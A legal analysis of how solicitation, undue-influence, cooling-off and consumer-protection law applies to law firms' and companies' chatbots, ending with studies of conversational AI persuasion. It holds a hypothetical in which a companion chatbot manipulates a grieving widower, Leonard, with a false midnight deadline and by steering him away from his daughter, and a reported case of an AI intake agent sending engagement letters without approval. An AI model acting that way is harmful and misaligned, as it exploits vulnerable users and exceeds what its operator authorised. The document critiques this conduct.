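Some states never followed the ABA. Kansas Courts' *Rule 7.3 Solicitation of Clients*, whose last listed amendment took effect in 2014, forbids soliciting by "in-person, live telephone, or real-time electronic contact". Alaska uses the same phrase, according to a chart from AILA, the immigration lawyers' association. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Rule 7.3 Solicitation of Clients* (2025) would also keep the phrase, so it doesn't survive only because states failed to update their rules.

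A text conversation with a chatbot is electronic and takes place in real time, so Kansas's ban appears to cover the firm's first message and what follows. The firm could argue that its opening text is one of the recorded and electronic solicitations Kansas allows if they carry the words "Advertising Material" at the beginning and end. It could also point out that the comments, like the ABA's, describe a "direct interpersonal encounter". But the rule itself does not mention a person on the lawyer's side, so it is easier to apply to a machine than the ABA's current text.

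Texas has the clearest wording for a chatbot. Legal Ethics Texas' *Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct* covers telephone, social media and other electronic communication that a lawyer initiates "in a live or electronically interactive manner". An AI voice that calls the woman is interactive even if a court decides it is not live. So is a chatbot that texts her and answers her replies, but an email she can set aside is not. Texas also forbids lawyers to send any communication that involves overreaching or undue influence, whether or not it is solicitation, so this rule could protect the woman who opened the chat window herself.

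New York moved in the opposite direction this year. Its former rule, *Solicitation and recommendation of professional employment* (New York Codes, Rules and Regulations), prohibited soliciting strangers by telephone or by "interactive computer-accessed communication", which included chat rooms and instant messages. It did not require the telephone call to be live or the caller to be human. *Joint Order of the Departments of the New York State Supreme Court* (New York State Supreme Court, Appellate Division, 2026) replaced this from 1 June with the ABA's "live person-to-person contact". Using a chatbot to start a conversation with an accident victim by text broke the old rule but could be lawful under the new one. The old rule also clearly prohibited AI telephone calls, but it is now arguable whether they are forbidden.

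The New York County Lawyers Association's *NYCLA Professional Ethics Committee responds to the OCA with Comments* (2026) had warned in February that deleting the computer term could leave lawyers unsure how the rules applied to website intake tools run by outside vendors. The committee supported the reform but wanted the courts to make clear that they meant to simplify the rules, not narrow them. The reform did narrow the rules, at least for text conversations.

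The New York state bar's comments on the new rule almost certainly contain a misprint. In the ABA's version, a message to the general public, such as a website, is not a solicitation. New York's version omits the "not". Read literally, it would make every law firm's website a solicitation. That contradicts the rule itself, which requires a solicitation to be directed at a specific person, and the courts have not adopted the comments.

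New York also removed its 30-day wait before lawyers could solicit accident victims. Gross (2026), in *The Amendments to the Advertising Rules*, reports that the bar committee behind the change thought the wait gave insurers and defendants time to settle before a victim had heard from a lawyer of her own. Justice Kennedy made a similar complaint about Florida's rule in 1995. A separate New York rule still makes lawyers on the defendant's side wait 30 days (15 if the victim faces an early filing deadline) before any unsolicited communication with her. That rule also covers their chatbots, whether spoken or written, because it depends only on who makes contact and when.

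### What bar associations advise about chatbots

Recent opinions on lawyers' chatbots mostly cover supervision and honesty, and do not settle whether a chatbot counts as live contact. The Florida Bar's *Opinion 24-1* (2024) allows lawyers to use generative AI if they follow the advertising rules, among other duties. According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers should take these precautions when using artificial intelligence*, the opinion makes lawyers responsible if their chatbot misleads prospective clients or sends messages that are "inappropriately intrusive or coercive".

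Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications*, approved in February 2026, addresses solicitation more directly. The Oregon provision it discusses depends on the client's condition rather than the medium. A lawyer may not solicit someone if the lawyer knows, or reasonably should know, that the person's physical, emotional or mental state prevents her from using reasonable judgment in choosing a lawyer. Because a person might notice such a state when a chatbot would not, the opinion advises lawyers to review the chatbot's conversations promptly and to interview each prospective client before taking her on.

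The interview would help the injured woman by putting time between the chat and the contract and by giving someone a chance to notice if she is in no condition to decide. It would not give her independent advice, since the interviewer works for the firm that wants her fee. The opinion also discusses an AI agent whose goal is to "engage a person to become a client". Such an agent might send her an engagement letter without telling anyone at the firm, and she could reasonably conclude that she had a lawyer. The bar recommends requiring a lawyer's approval for independent actions like this.

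Under the usual supervision rule, a lawyer can be responsible for a non-lawyer's conduct. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) notes that the Oregon opinion applies this rule to the company that supplies the chatbot and does not treat the AI agent itself as an assistant. This matters for the "person-to-person" question because if a bar regarded the chatbot as equivalent to a human assistant, it could more easily regard the chatbot's telephone call as equivalent to a human call.

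The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 1294* (March 2026), written under the old rule, deals with who starts the contact. It considers a website that invites people to record their experiences at work. An algorithm searches the entries for possible legal claims and shows them, without names, to employment lawyers. An interested lawyer pays to have the website ask the user whether she wants to be contacted. The bar's ethics committee decided that this was not solicitation, because the user had in effect requested the contact.

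This is a generous interpretation, since the algorithm finds the claim and the lawyer asks to be introduced before the user knows about either. The committee made it depend on real consent. The website must tell users clearly, before they enter anything confidential, that lawyers will see the information and may follow up, and a sentence buried in the terms and conditions is not enough. The operator of a chatbot that sends the first message could use the same argument, but only if the recipient had knowingly agreed to hear from it.

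### Interactive dialogue in British financial law

Britain's rules on promoting investments define live contact without mentioning a person on the seller's side. Under the Financial Promotion Order 2005, a communication is "real time" if it is made in a personal visit, a telephone conversation or "other interactive dialogue". The Order lists three signs that a communication is not real time: many people receive it in identical terms, the system used to send it normally keeps a record the recipient can consult later, and that system does not normally enable or require an immediate response.

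A text conversation with a chatbot leaves a record, but it shows none of the other signs. The chatbot writes each answer for one reader, and the system lets her reply at once. The signs are not conclusive, but they suggest that a text chatbot selling investments communicates in real time under the British test, whereas the ABA would group it with letters. The results differ because the ABA's drafters were concerned with whether the reader feels pressure to answer immediately, while the British test, by using the word "enable", also covers whether she can.

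The Order then separates solicited from unsolicited dialogue. A dialogue is solicited if the customer started it or expressly requested it. Failing to opt out does not count as a request. Accepting standard terms does not count either, unless the customer also clearly indicates that she is willing to be contacted. It must also be clear at the start what kind of investment the seller will discuss, so a customer who opens a chat to ask about her savings account has not solicited a sales pitch for shares.

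The distinction affects which exemptions a seller can use. An unauthorised business may not normally promote investments unless an authorised firm approves the promotion. One exemption, for promotions to people certified as wealthy, covers writing and solicited dialogue but not unsolicited dialogue. The regulator's conduct rules also prevent authorised firms from approving another business's promotion if it will be made in an interactive dialogue. This restriction makes sense for chatbots, because nobody can check an answer in advance if it depends on what the customer types.

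### Artificial voices on the telephone

American telephone law restricts artificial voices more than human ones. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" in calls to mobile and home telephones unless the recipient has consented beforehand or an exception applies, such as an emergency. The recipient can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful. A human caller who dials the number does not need this consent, although other telemarketing rules may apply.

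In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Act. A month earlier, calls imitating President Biden had discouraged people in New Hampshire from voting in a primary election. The ruling now carries less weight because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that federal trial courts hearing lawsuits under the Act do not have to accept the FCC's interpretation of it. Those courts also do not have to accept the FCC's requirement that consent to marketing calls be in writing.

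The FCC has the better argument, because a computer-generated voice is artificial whether or not it can hold a conversation. A defendant could now argue that Congress was thinking of machines that play a fixed message, and that a voice that listens and replies is more like a live caller. But Congress listed artificial voices separately from recorded ones, so "artificial" should cover something other than a recording.

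The Act and the ABA's rule could therefore produce opposite results. If "person-to-person" requires a human caller, a law firm's AI call would fall outside the solicitation ban but violate the Act unless the woman has consented, while a call from a human would violate the ban but not the Act.

### The three cases under each rule

In the British entries, the seller is offering the woman an investment instead of legal services. In the American entries, the firm must also avoid false statements in every case.

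| Rule | She opens the chat window | An AI voice telephones her | A chatbot texts her first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA model rule since 2018, Minnesota, and New York since June 2026 | Not a solicitation | Unclear: depends on whether "person-to-person" requires a human caller | Allowed, unless she has asked not to be contacted or it coerces or harasses her |
| Kansas | Not a solicitation | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden, though the firm could call its first text a written advertisement |
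| New York until June 2026 | Not a solicitation | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Texas | Not a solicitation, but the firm may not use undue influence | Forbidden | Forbidden if the chatbot converses with her |
| Oregon's rule on the client's condition | The firm should check that she can exercise reasonable judgment | Forbidden if the firm should know that she cannot | Forbidden if the firm should know that she cannot |
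| British investment promotions | Solicited real-time contact, if she expects that subject | Unsolicited real-time contact | Probably unsolicited real-time contact |
| US rule on artificial voices | Does not apply | Forbidden without her prior consent | Does not apply, because a text has no voice |

The first column is less certain if the website opens the chat window itself. 2Civility, a publication of the Illinois commission on lawyers' professionalism, compares a law firm's chatbot to a shop assistant who greets customers at the door. Under the ABA's rule, a greeting to every visitor is a message to the public. But once the woman has described her crash, the chatbot is talking to a specific person who needs a lawyer. The firm would argue that anything the chatbot offers her after that is a reply to her questions.

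That argument is reasonable if she asked whether the firm would take her case, but much weaker if she only wanted to know who pays the hospital and the chatbot kept returning to the contract. The British requirement that the subject be clear at the start lets a regulator distinguish these conversations. The ABA's rule depends on who began the communication and has no similar test for a change of subject.

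## Applying the law of undue influence and high-pressure selling

Most solicitation rules for lawyers stop protecting a client once she starts the conversation, but contract law and consumer law may still help her. Contract law lets people cancel agreements obtained through undue influence. Consumer law limits how businesses sell and gives some buyers time to change their minds. Both generally allow sellers to approach people, and both cover other businesses, such as roofers, as well as lawyers.

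### A resignation signed in an apartment

Donald Odorizzi taught at an elementary school in California's Bloomfield School District. On 10 June 1964 police arrested him on charges of homosexual activity, which was then a crime. By the next day he had been questioned, booked and released on bail, and had not slept for 40 hours. The district superintendent and his school's principal then came to his apartment. According to his complaint, they said they were trying to help him and there was no time to consult a lawyer. They told him the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest unless he resigned at once, but that if he resigned it would keep the matter quiet and he could still find a teaching job elsewhere. He signed the resignation. The criminal charges were dismissed in July, and when the district refused to take him back, he sued to cancel the resignation.

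The trial court dismissed Odorizzi's claim on the pleadings. The California Court of Appeal revived it in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), though it rejected most of his arguments. It held that the threat of dismissal was not duress, because the district had a right and even a duty to start proceedings against him. He had not made out a case of fraud, and he could not plead mistake because he had known the material facts. That left undue influence, which the court described as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". The court held that his account, if true, could justify cancelling the resignation, but it did not decide whether the account was true.

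Undue influence has two elements, weakness on one side and excessive pressure on the other. The weakness can be temporary and fall well short of mental incapacity. Age, illness, grief or exhaustion may be enough. The court also reasoned that extraordinary pressure on a person of normal capacities creates as bad a mismatch as ordinary pressure on a weak one. That reasoning could protect users of a very persuasive AI system even if they are not especially vulnerable. But the court acknowledged that judges had rarely let anyone out of a bargain because of the other side's strength alone.

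The earlier cases it discussed are more typical. A day or two after a man's funeral, four of his relatives persuaded his pregnant widow to sign over her interest in his estate. A broker and four companions arrived at a landowner's house at 1 a.m. and told her that a deal would fall through if she waited until morning to get advice. An agent spent two hours persuading a woman in a hospital cast to give up her injury claim for a small sum, and she signed to make him stop. Like Ohralik, that agent approached an injured woman in her hospital bed, and a court could undo the deal without any rule against the visit.

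The California Court of Appeal also described how the school district could have behaved. The superintendent could have called Odorizzi into his office a day or two later, explained the charges and the option of resigning, told him he could consult a lawyer, and asked for an answer the next day. The choice would have been just as unpleasant, but he would have had little basis for complaint.

The law of undue influence does not protect people from ordinary regret. A woman who buys a dress on impulse cannot return it just because the saleswoman used every trick she knew. The remedy also comes late, because the person who gave in has to sue over each agreement separately and prove what happened.

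### Whether a chatbot's operator can hold a position of trust

English law makes that proof easier when one party trusted the other. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords decided eight appeals together, most of them about wives who had mortgaged their homes to secure their husbands' debts. The claimant can raise a presumption of undue influence by proving that she placed trust and confidence in the other party over her affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other party must then show that she decided freely. In some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the law assumes the influence without requiring proof, but it does not do so for marriage.

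The claimant does not have to prove any misconduct. In a judgment published by BAILII, the Court of Appeal said that the presumption of undue influence rests on public policy, and that the recipient of a large gift must show the donor gave it after "full, free and informed thought". Maitland Chambers' *Kenneth Hart & Ors v Susan Burbidge & Ors* (2013) summarises a dispute over property that a mother had transferred while her daughter was handling her affairs. The judge found no evidence that the daughter had coerced her mother, but held that *Etridge* applied because the mother depended on her.

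A chatbot cannot be sued, so any position of trust would have to belong to its operator. There is a good argument that an operator can hold one. Someone who tells a companion chatbot about her debts and her marriage every night, and usually takes its advice, may depend on it as much as that mother depended on her daughter. The operator encourages her to confide in the chatbot, controls its instructions and receives her money. It should not be able to profit from her trust and then deny responsibility for it because she trusted the chatbot's character rather than the company.

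The operator would reply that it is an ordinary seller. In *Odorizzi* the court recognised a confidential relationship only where a person trusts another "with justification". It refused to presume one between employer and employee, particularly when they were negotiating an end to the job and each had to look after their own interests. A user who knows that a company is offering her a subscription is also bargaining with it. This reply is convincing for a labelled sales agent that a shopper asks about a vacuum cleaner, but much weaker for a service that the operator promotes as a confidant or financial adviser, where the user is paying for a relationship of trust.

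Even then, the English presumption would rarely help with a small purchase, because a $10 subscription needs no explanation. The presumption could help a user who gave her savings to the operator, or who signed a contract for the $14,000 roof because the assistant that managed her money told her to.

In that second case, the roofer and the assistant's operator may be different companies. Similarly, in *Etridge*, any pressure came from the husband, but the bank held the mortgage. The House of Lords required a bank to take precautions whenever a wife guaranteed her husband's debts. According to Estates Gazette, the bank must ask the wife directly which solicitor she wants to advise her and get written confirmation that the solicitor has explained the transaction. This duty covers guarantees rather than ordinary purchases, but it is a useful precedent for arguing that a seller who benefits from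 another company's trusted chatbot should have to check that the buyer has had independent advice.

### California's definition for elder abuse

California has a more detailed definition of undue influence for cases of abuse against older and dependent adults. The *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines it as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. A court must consider the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority, the tactics used and the fairness of the result. An unfair result alone does not prove undue influence.

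Several details of undue influence law fit chatbots well. The vulnerabilities include isolation, dependency and emotional distress, and the court asks whether the influencer knew or should have known about them. The tactics include haste, secrecy, inappropriate timing and the "use of affection", none of which appears to require a human. The examples of apparent authority fit less well. They include doctors, lawyers, relatives, spiritual advisers and experts, but not friends, although the list is open-ended.

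*CA AB140*, the California Legislature's bill that introduced the definition, also refers to "a person or entity" that takes an older person's property, including through an agreement, so a company could be liable for what its chatbot did. *Cal. Prob. Code § 86* (2013) adopts the same definition for matters such as wills, as a supplement to the common law. Ordinary contract disputes still use a definition from 1872, according to Quinn and Heisler's *Undue Influence* (2019).

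### A yearly subscription sold before midnight

Suppose that Leonard, who is 71, lost his wife in the spring. For two months he has talked to a companion chatbot on its free plan, usually at night. One evening at 11.46 he writes that he can't sleep and the house is too quiet. The chatbot replies that it is glad he came, but that at midnight it will lose its memory of their conversations unless he buys the yearly plan, which costs $120 tonight and $240 tomorrow. Leonard writes that his daughter manages his accounts and he will ask her in the morning. "She may not understand what we have," the chatbot answers, "and by morning I won't remember you." He writes that he is tired, and the chatbot replies, "Then let's get this done so you can rest. One tap and I'll still be here tomorrow." He buys the plan at 11.53.

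*Odorizzi* lists seven signs of excessive persuasion and treats several of them together as evidence of it.

1. The parties discuss the deal at an unusual or inappropriate time. Nobody woke Leonard, and he often talks to the chatbot at this hour. But it is an odd hour to arrange a yearly contract, and the chatbot raised the subject just after he said he couldn't sleep. The sign is present, though less clearly than when the broker knocked at 1 a.m.

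2. They complete it in an unusual place. This sign has little meaning online. The superintendent's visit to Odorizzi's apartment was unusual because school officials normally do business in an office, whereas people buy things on their phones everywhere.

3. The persuader insists on finishing at once. The chatbot does this twice, first with the midnight deadline and then when Leonard says he is tired.

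4. The persuader puts extreme emphasis on the consequences of delay. Leonard would pay twice as much and lose a companion that remembers his wife. It would not be a complete answer that both warnings were true, because the school district really could have dismissed Odorizzi. And here the operator chose the deadline itself.

5. Several persuaders act together against one person. There is only one chatbot. Even if the service runs several models behind it, Leonard does not feel outnumbered, so this sign is absent.

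6. The weaker party has no independent adviser. Leonard is alone, but so are most people who shop on a phone. By itself, this says almost nothing about pressure.

7. The persuader says there is no time to consult an adviser. The chatbot never quite says so. But it suggests that Leonard's daughter would not understand, and it sets a deadline that will pass before he can ask her. That has the same effect, and it is the strongest evidence in the conversation.

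Leonard would also have to show weakness, and his grief and lack of sleep resemble Odorizzi's condition. He would probably have enough to start a case in California, but winning it would be harder. The operator would compare him to the woman who bought the dress, and point out that he could have closed the app at any time without getting anyone out of his home. California's elder-abuse definition would help him on affection, haste and what the operator should have known. But it also requires an inequitable result, and $120 may be a fair price for a service he uses every night.

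The chatbot could have sold him the same plan without any of these problems by mentioning the price one afternoon, keeping the offer open for a week and encouraging him to talk to his daughter. A score for online conversations based on the seven signs should therefore give most weight to the third, fourth and seventh, since the place and the lack of an adviser barely distinguish a pressured sale from an ordinary one.

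### Three days to cancel a doorstep sale

Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $120. Consumer law can avoid this problem by giving every buyer in a certain type of sale the right to cancel, whether or not the seller applied pressure. The best-known American example is the Cooling-Off Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, issued in 1972. Under *§ 429.1 The Rule* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the seller must tell the buyer in writing and aloud that she has until midnight on the third business day after the sale to cancel. If she cancels, the seller has ten business days to return her money.

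The FTC explained its reasons in the Federal Register (1972). High-pressure tactics were the leading cause of complaints about doorstep selling. One couple agreed to buy a $500 encyclopedia at 11.30 p.m. after a three-hour discussion and regretted it the next morning. A salesman sold a fire alarm by showing a customer pictures of burned children. Witnesses said that people can walk out of a shop but not out of their own living room, and that many are too polite to tell a visitor to go. A newspaper editor who handled thousands of complaints said people often told him, "I was lonely and he was somebody to talk to." Leonard's situation is very similar, although he could have ended the conversation more easily.

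The FTC also cited a survey in which roughly half of consumers had regretted buying something from a direct seller and had met substantial resistance when they tried to cancel. But most of its evidence was complaints and individual stories, which cannot show what share of doorstep sales involved pressure. It had even weaker grounds for claiming that reports of fewer complaints in states with cooling-off laws proved that the remedy worked. At the same hearings, a witness from Michigan, which already had such a law, said that her office had received 68 complaints about doorstep sales, and that the customer had tried to cancel within three business days in only seven of them.

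The FTC's decision to apply the rule to visits that the buyer had requested is useful for thinking about chatbots. One woman in the hearing record had invited a salesman after seeing an advertisement for a cheap patio roof, then found that the bargain was bait. The FTC therefore gave much less weight to who started the contact than Justice Powell did in *Ohralik*.

It also excluded sales under $25, because a salesperson could not make a living from long, high-pressure visits that brought in so little. A chatbot can spend three hours trying to sell a $10 subscription at little cost to its operator, so a similar exemption for chatbots would need a different justification.

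The Federal Trade Commission's *16 CFR Part 429* applies when a seller or representative "personally solicits" a sale and the buyer agrees somewhere other than the seller's place of business. The minimum purchase price is still $25 for sales at the buyer's home and is $130 elsewhere. The rule excludes sales made entirely by mail or telephone.

Leonard could argue that he bought the plan at home and that a chat is neither mail nor a telephone call. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) added the word "internet" to the name of another rule, *16 CFR Part 435*, so it could have mentioned the internet in the Cooling-Off Rule too. But he would probably lose, because a chatbot does not "personally" solicit in any ordinary sense, and the FTC's advice to consumers treats sales made entirely online as outside the rule. The homeowner is better protected if the roofer's chatbot only books a visit and she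 signs the contract with a salesperson at her kitchen table, because the rule covers invited visits.

### Limits on telephone selling

The FTC exempted telephone sales in 1972, reasoning that they lacked the typical features of a doorstep sale. But in 1994 Congress told the agency to write rules against deceptive and abusive telemarketing, including patterns of calls that a reasonable person would find coercive, and the FTC issued the Telemarketing Sales Rule in 1995.

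The Telemarketing Sales Rule forbids threats, intimidation, obscene language and repeated calls meant to annoy or harass. Sellers may not call a home before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. without prior consent. They must promptly disclose who is selling, what they are selling and that this is a sales call. They must also have the customer's express informed consent before charging her. By restricting hours, the FTC turned one of the *Odorizzi* signs into a fixed limit that requires no evidence about the listener's state of mind.

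The rule covers sales and fundraising campaigns that use telephones and involve more than one interstate call. It exempts many calls that customers make themselves, including most responses to general advertisements. If an AI voice called Leonard at 11.46 p.m. to sell him a subscription, the hour alone would make the call a violation unless he had agreed to such calls. Separate restrictions on artificial voices would also apply. A typed chat in an app is not a telephone call, even if he uses the app on his phone.

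But the Telemarketing Sales Rule would do little to limit pressure during a call. It restricts when and how often sellers call and forbids lies and threats, though it has no general test for other kinds of pressure. A caller who rings at 3 p.m. may truthfully say that a discount ends at midnight, answer every objection and discourage the customer from waiting for her daughter.

### The European test for aggressive selling

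The European Union does have such a test. Its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to almost any dealing between a business and a consumer, before, during or after a sale and in any medium. It covers an online chat, whoever started the conversation.

A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, or is likely to, and so leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. The directive defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. This is narrower than the everyday meaning because the trader must already have some power over her. But a regulator can act without finding an injured buyer if the practice is likely to impair choice in this way, which makes the test closer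 to a preventive ban than to a lawsuit like Odorizzi's.

Under the directive, courts must consider timing, location, persistence, threatening language, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Leonard told the chatbot about his wife's death, and it used her absence from the house to sell him a plan. The operator should not succeed in arguing that none of its employees knew about the death if it designed the system to store what users reveal and use it in sales conversations, but the directive was not written with this situation in mind. If the operator can foresee that its practice will particularly affect a vulnerable group, such as bereaved people, a court may judge the practice by its effect on an average member of that group.

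The EU's Court of Justice considered a similarly hurried sale in *Orange Polska* (2019), about a telephone company whose couriers brought contracts to customers' homes and waited for a signature. The court held that this was not aggressive in itself but could become so if the courier pressed the customer. One example is a warning that she would get worse terms if she delayed, which is almost what Leonard's chatbot told him.

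The directive also bans some practices in all circumstances. One is falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time in order to get an immediate decision. If the plan still costs $120 on Wednesday, the operator has broken this rule, whether or not the claim impaired Leonard's freedom of choice. Another banned practice is persistent, unwanted solicitation by telephone, email or other remote media, which could cover a chatbot that keeps messaging him after he has asked it to stop. These rules apply alongside the EU AI Act's separate ban on certain manipulative AI systems.

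### Whether buyers use the right to cancel

European consumers can also withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, except for some digital content they agree to receive immediately. An American legislature could similarly extend the three-day rule to chatbot sales, but before relying on that rule, it should consider how few buyers cancel.

In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, Sovern (2014) reports on a 2010 telephone survey of American businesses he thought were subject to cooling-off laws. His assistants called 1,875 businesses and got answers from 200, mostly home-improvement contractors, with some gyms. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice of the right to cancel, 35 per cent said that no buyers cancelled within three days, and another 29 per cent said that fewer than 1 per cent did. Only 3 per cent of the businesses said that at least a tenth of their customers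 cancelled.

Earlier studies found much the same. In 1969 researchers at Yale concluded that a one-day cooling-off period in Connecticut had benefited consumers very little. In 1981 the FTC sponsored a survey of more than 1,400 consumers. Many had bought something in a sale that the Cooling-Off Rule should have covered, but none had used the rule to cancel. In a companion survey, direct-selling companies reported that customers cancelled 0.3 per cent of contracts within three days, although about a third of the executives lacked the figures or left cancellations to distributors.

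These numbers are low, but they do not prove that cooling-off periods fail. Most of the buyers in the 1981 consumer survey were very satisfied with what they had bought, and businesses might treat customers better because they know customers can cancel. Sovern accepts that the sellers who answered his survey may have been more conscientious than those who refused. Fourteen of those who answered mentioned, without being asked, that other firms used high-pressure tactics or that customers had complained of them. In Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), he suggests that sellers may be offering better deals, but adds that the right to cancel may be doing no good. Either way, more than four-fifths of the merchants who answered his question about cost said the right to cancel had cost them little or nothing.

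Some unhappy buyers probably fail to cancel. Sovern told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many discover the problem too late (*Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract*, 2014). In the 1981 survey, 82 per cent of buyers received their goods only after the three days had passed. People also become attached to things quickly. In one experiment, researchers handed out mugs and chocolate bars at random, and about nine in ten people refused to swap. Buyers also tend to dismiss evidence that they made a mistake, and overestimate how likely they are to return something later.

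The way sellers explain the right to cancel may also matter. Among merchants who gave only written notice, 53 per cent said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27 per cent of those who also mentioned the right aloud. Sovern concludes that spoken notice makes people more likely to cancel. This is plausible because many customers do not read contracts, but merchants who mention the right may also have different products or customers. One merchant said his firm avoided the subject because mentioning it might "induce a cancellation". Another brought it up when customers hesitated, to show them they had options. A chatbot could also use the right to cancel to close a sale, and Leonard might have tapped even sooner if it had told him he could always change his mind.

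Leonard can use a companion chatbot as soon as he subscribes and judge it within three days, which avoids one weakness of the doorstep rule. But he was attached to it before he paid. A doorstep salesman leaves once the customer has signed, but the chatbot will talk to Leonard on each of the three nights when he might cancel. In the 1981 survey, 27 per cent of the small group of dissatisfied buyers who did nothing said they had not wanted to offend the salesperson. Leonard could feel the same reluctance if the chatbot tells him it is glad he stayed.

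An opt-in rule might work better than a cooling-off period. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* describes research at Deakin University in Australia in which customers with a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. About 30 per cent responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. This suggests that a buyer's failure to cancel within three days is weak evidence that she is content. Under an opt-in rule, Leonard's subscription would lapse unless he confirmed it the next day, and he would not have to tell the chatbot he was leaving.

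## Checking whether conversation with AI persuades more than written text

The U.S. Supreme Court relied on common experience for its view that live requests are harder to resist than letters. Psychologists have since tested that view by having people make the same request through different channels, and other researchers have compared conversations with AI to static messages.

### The same request in person, by telephone and in writing

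In *Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016), 45 students each asked ten strangers to fill in a questionnaire, either face to face on campus or by email, using scripts that were as similar as possible. On average, 7.15 of the ten strangers agreed in person and 0.21 by email. The students had expected just over five to agree either way.

Much of that gap probably comes from people who never opened the email, so it is weak evidence about pressure. A second experiment reduced this problem by looking only at people who had already accepted $1 to fill in a questionnaire and were then asked to correct a document for free. In person, 5.43 out of seven agreed, compared with 2.43 by email. The email figure is based on only 44 people, because most of the 210 who received the paid offer never completed the questionnaire. Those 44 were presumably more obliging than the rest, so the true gap may be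 wider.

People asked in person said they would feel more uncomfortable refusing, but there was a larger difference in how much they trusted the person asking. Someone who agrees because a stranger seems trustworthy is not necessarily under pressure, although a dishonest salesperson benefits from the same trust.

The same two researchers later tested more channels by having people ask friends to proofread half a page. Bohns told ABC7 News in *What's the best way to ask for a favor?* (2022) that about 80 per cent of those who asked in person got a yes, compared with about half of those who asked by telephone or video call. Email requests succeeded less than a third of the time. Reynolds (2022) notes in *Ask for help face-to-face, not via phone or email* that the reason is unclear from the results. People may find it awkward to refuse a friend in person, or they may feel warmer towards the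 friend and want to help.

Neither paper tested live typed chat, which is how most people talk to chatbots. Julian Conrads and Tommaso Reggiani tested it in an experiment they describe in *People are more likely to promise to help you* (LSE Business Review, 2016). A research assistant asked students to promise to complete a short online survey within 24 hours. The share who promised was 88 per cent face to face, 85 per cent by telephone, 78 per cent by live text chat, 67 per cent by email in the laboratory and 53 per cent by email at home.

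Conrads and Reggiani conclude that speech matters less than whether the exchange is live. They suggest that people answer a live request automatically, before thinking about the effort involved. That is close to the first of Justice Powell's reasons in *Ohralik*, and it casts some doubt on the American Bar Association's decision to group live chat with letters. But most of the students who promised to do the survey did not do it. The share who did ranged from 36 to 51 per cent, with no significant difference between channels. The students could also break their promise without consequence, unlike a homeowner who has signed a contract for a roof.

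All these requests came from people and were for small favours. The results support the courts' view of live contact between people, but they may not apply to chatbots, because refusing a chatbot disappoints nobody.

### A conversation against a 200-word message

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports what are probably the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then had a typed conversation with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated the position again afterwards. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these participants' final ratings with those of people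 who had no such conversation.

Some participants instead read a static 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. According to the accepted manuscript by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.94 points more, an increase of 41 per cent. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved it 3.60 points more, an increase of 52 per cent. A gain of 2.94 on 6.1 is 48 per cent, so one of the GPT-4o figures is probably a misprint. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

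This is good evidence that conversation with AI persuades more than a short text, although smaller earlier studies had suggested the opposite. The text was still about two-thirds as persuasive as the conversation. The models tested are now old, and since larger models tended to be more persuasive, current ones may well persuade more.

The experiment leaves out most of what worried the judges in the solicitation cases. It measures how far a conversation changes people's minds, but not how hard it is for them to say no. Participants had agreed to take part, nobody asked them for money, and they had nothing to lose by changing a number on a scale.

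### What made some chatbots more persuasive

Personal details about the listener made the models only slightly more persuasive, as Simon pointed out. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the participant which, depending on the experiment, included their initial rating, their written explanation of it, and details such as age, education and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5, and no method of personalisation added more than one point.

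That result concerns what a model knows about a participant before the conversation starts. A model without that information could still respond to whatever the participant typed, so the experiment does not show how much answering someone's actual objections adds to persuasion.

The researchers also randomly assigned each model one of eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that focus more on the listener did worse than the simple instruction: deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, and appealing to that person's own moral values.

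The number of factual claims seems to explain much of this. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Across all the conditions tested, the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

Training also made the chatbots more persuasive. The researchers built a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies each time, and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.32 points with two models that have freely available weights. The smaller one went from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. A retailer that knows which of its chats ended in a purchase could use the same method to train a sales agent.

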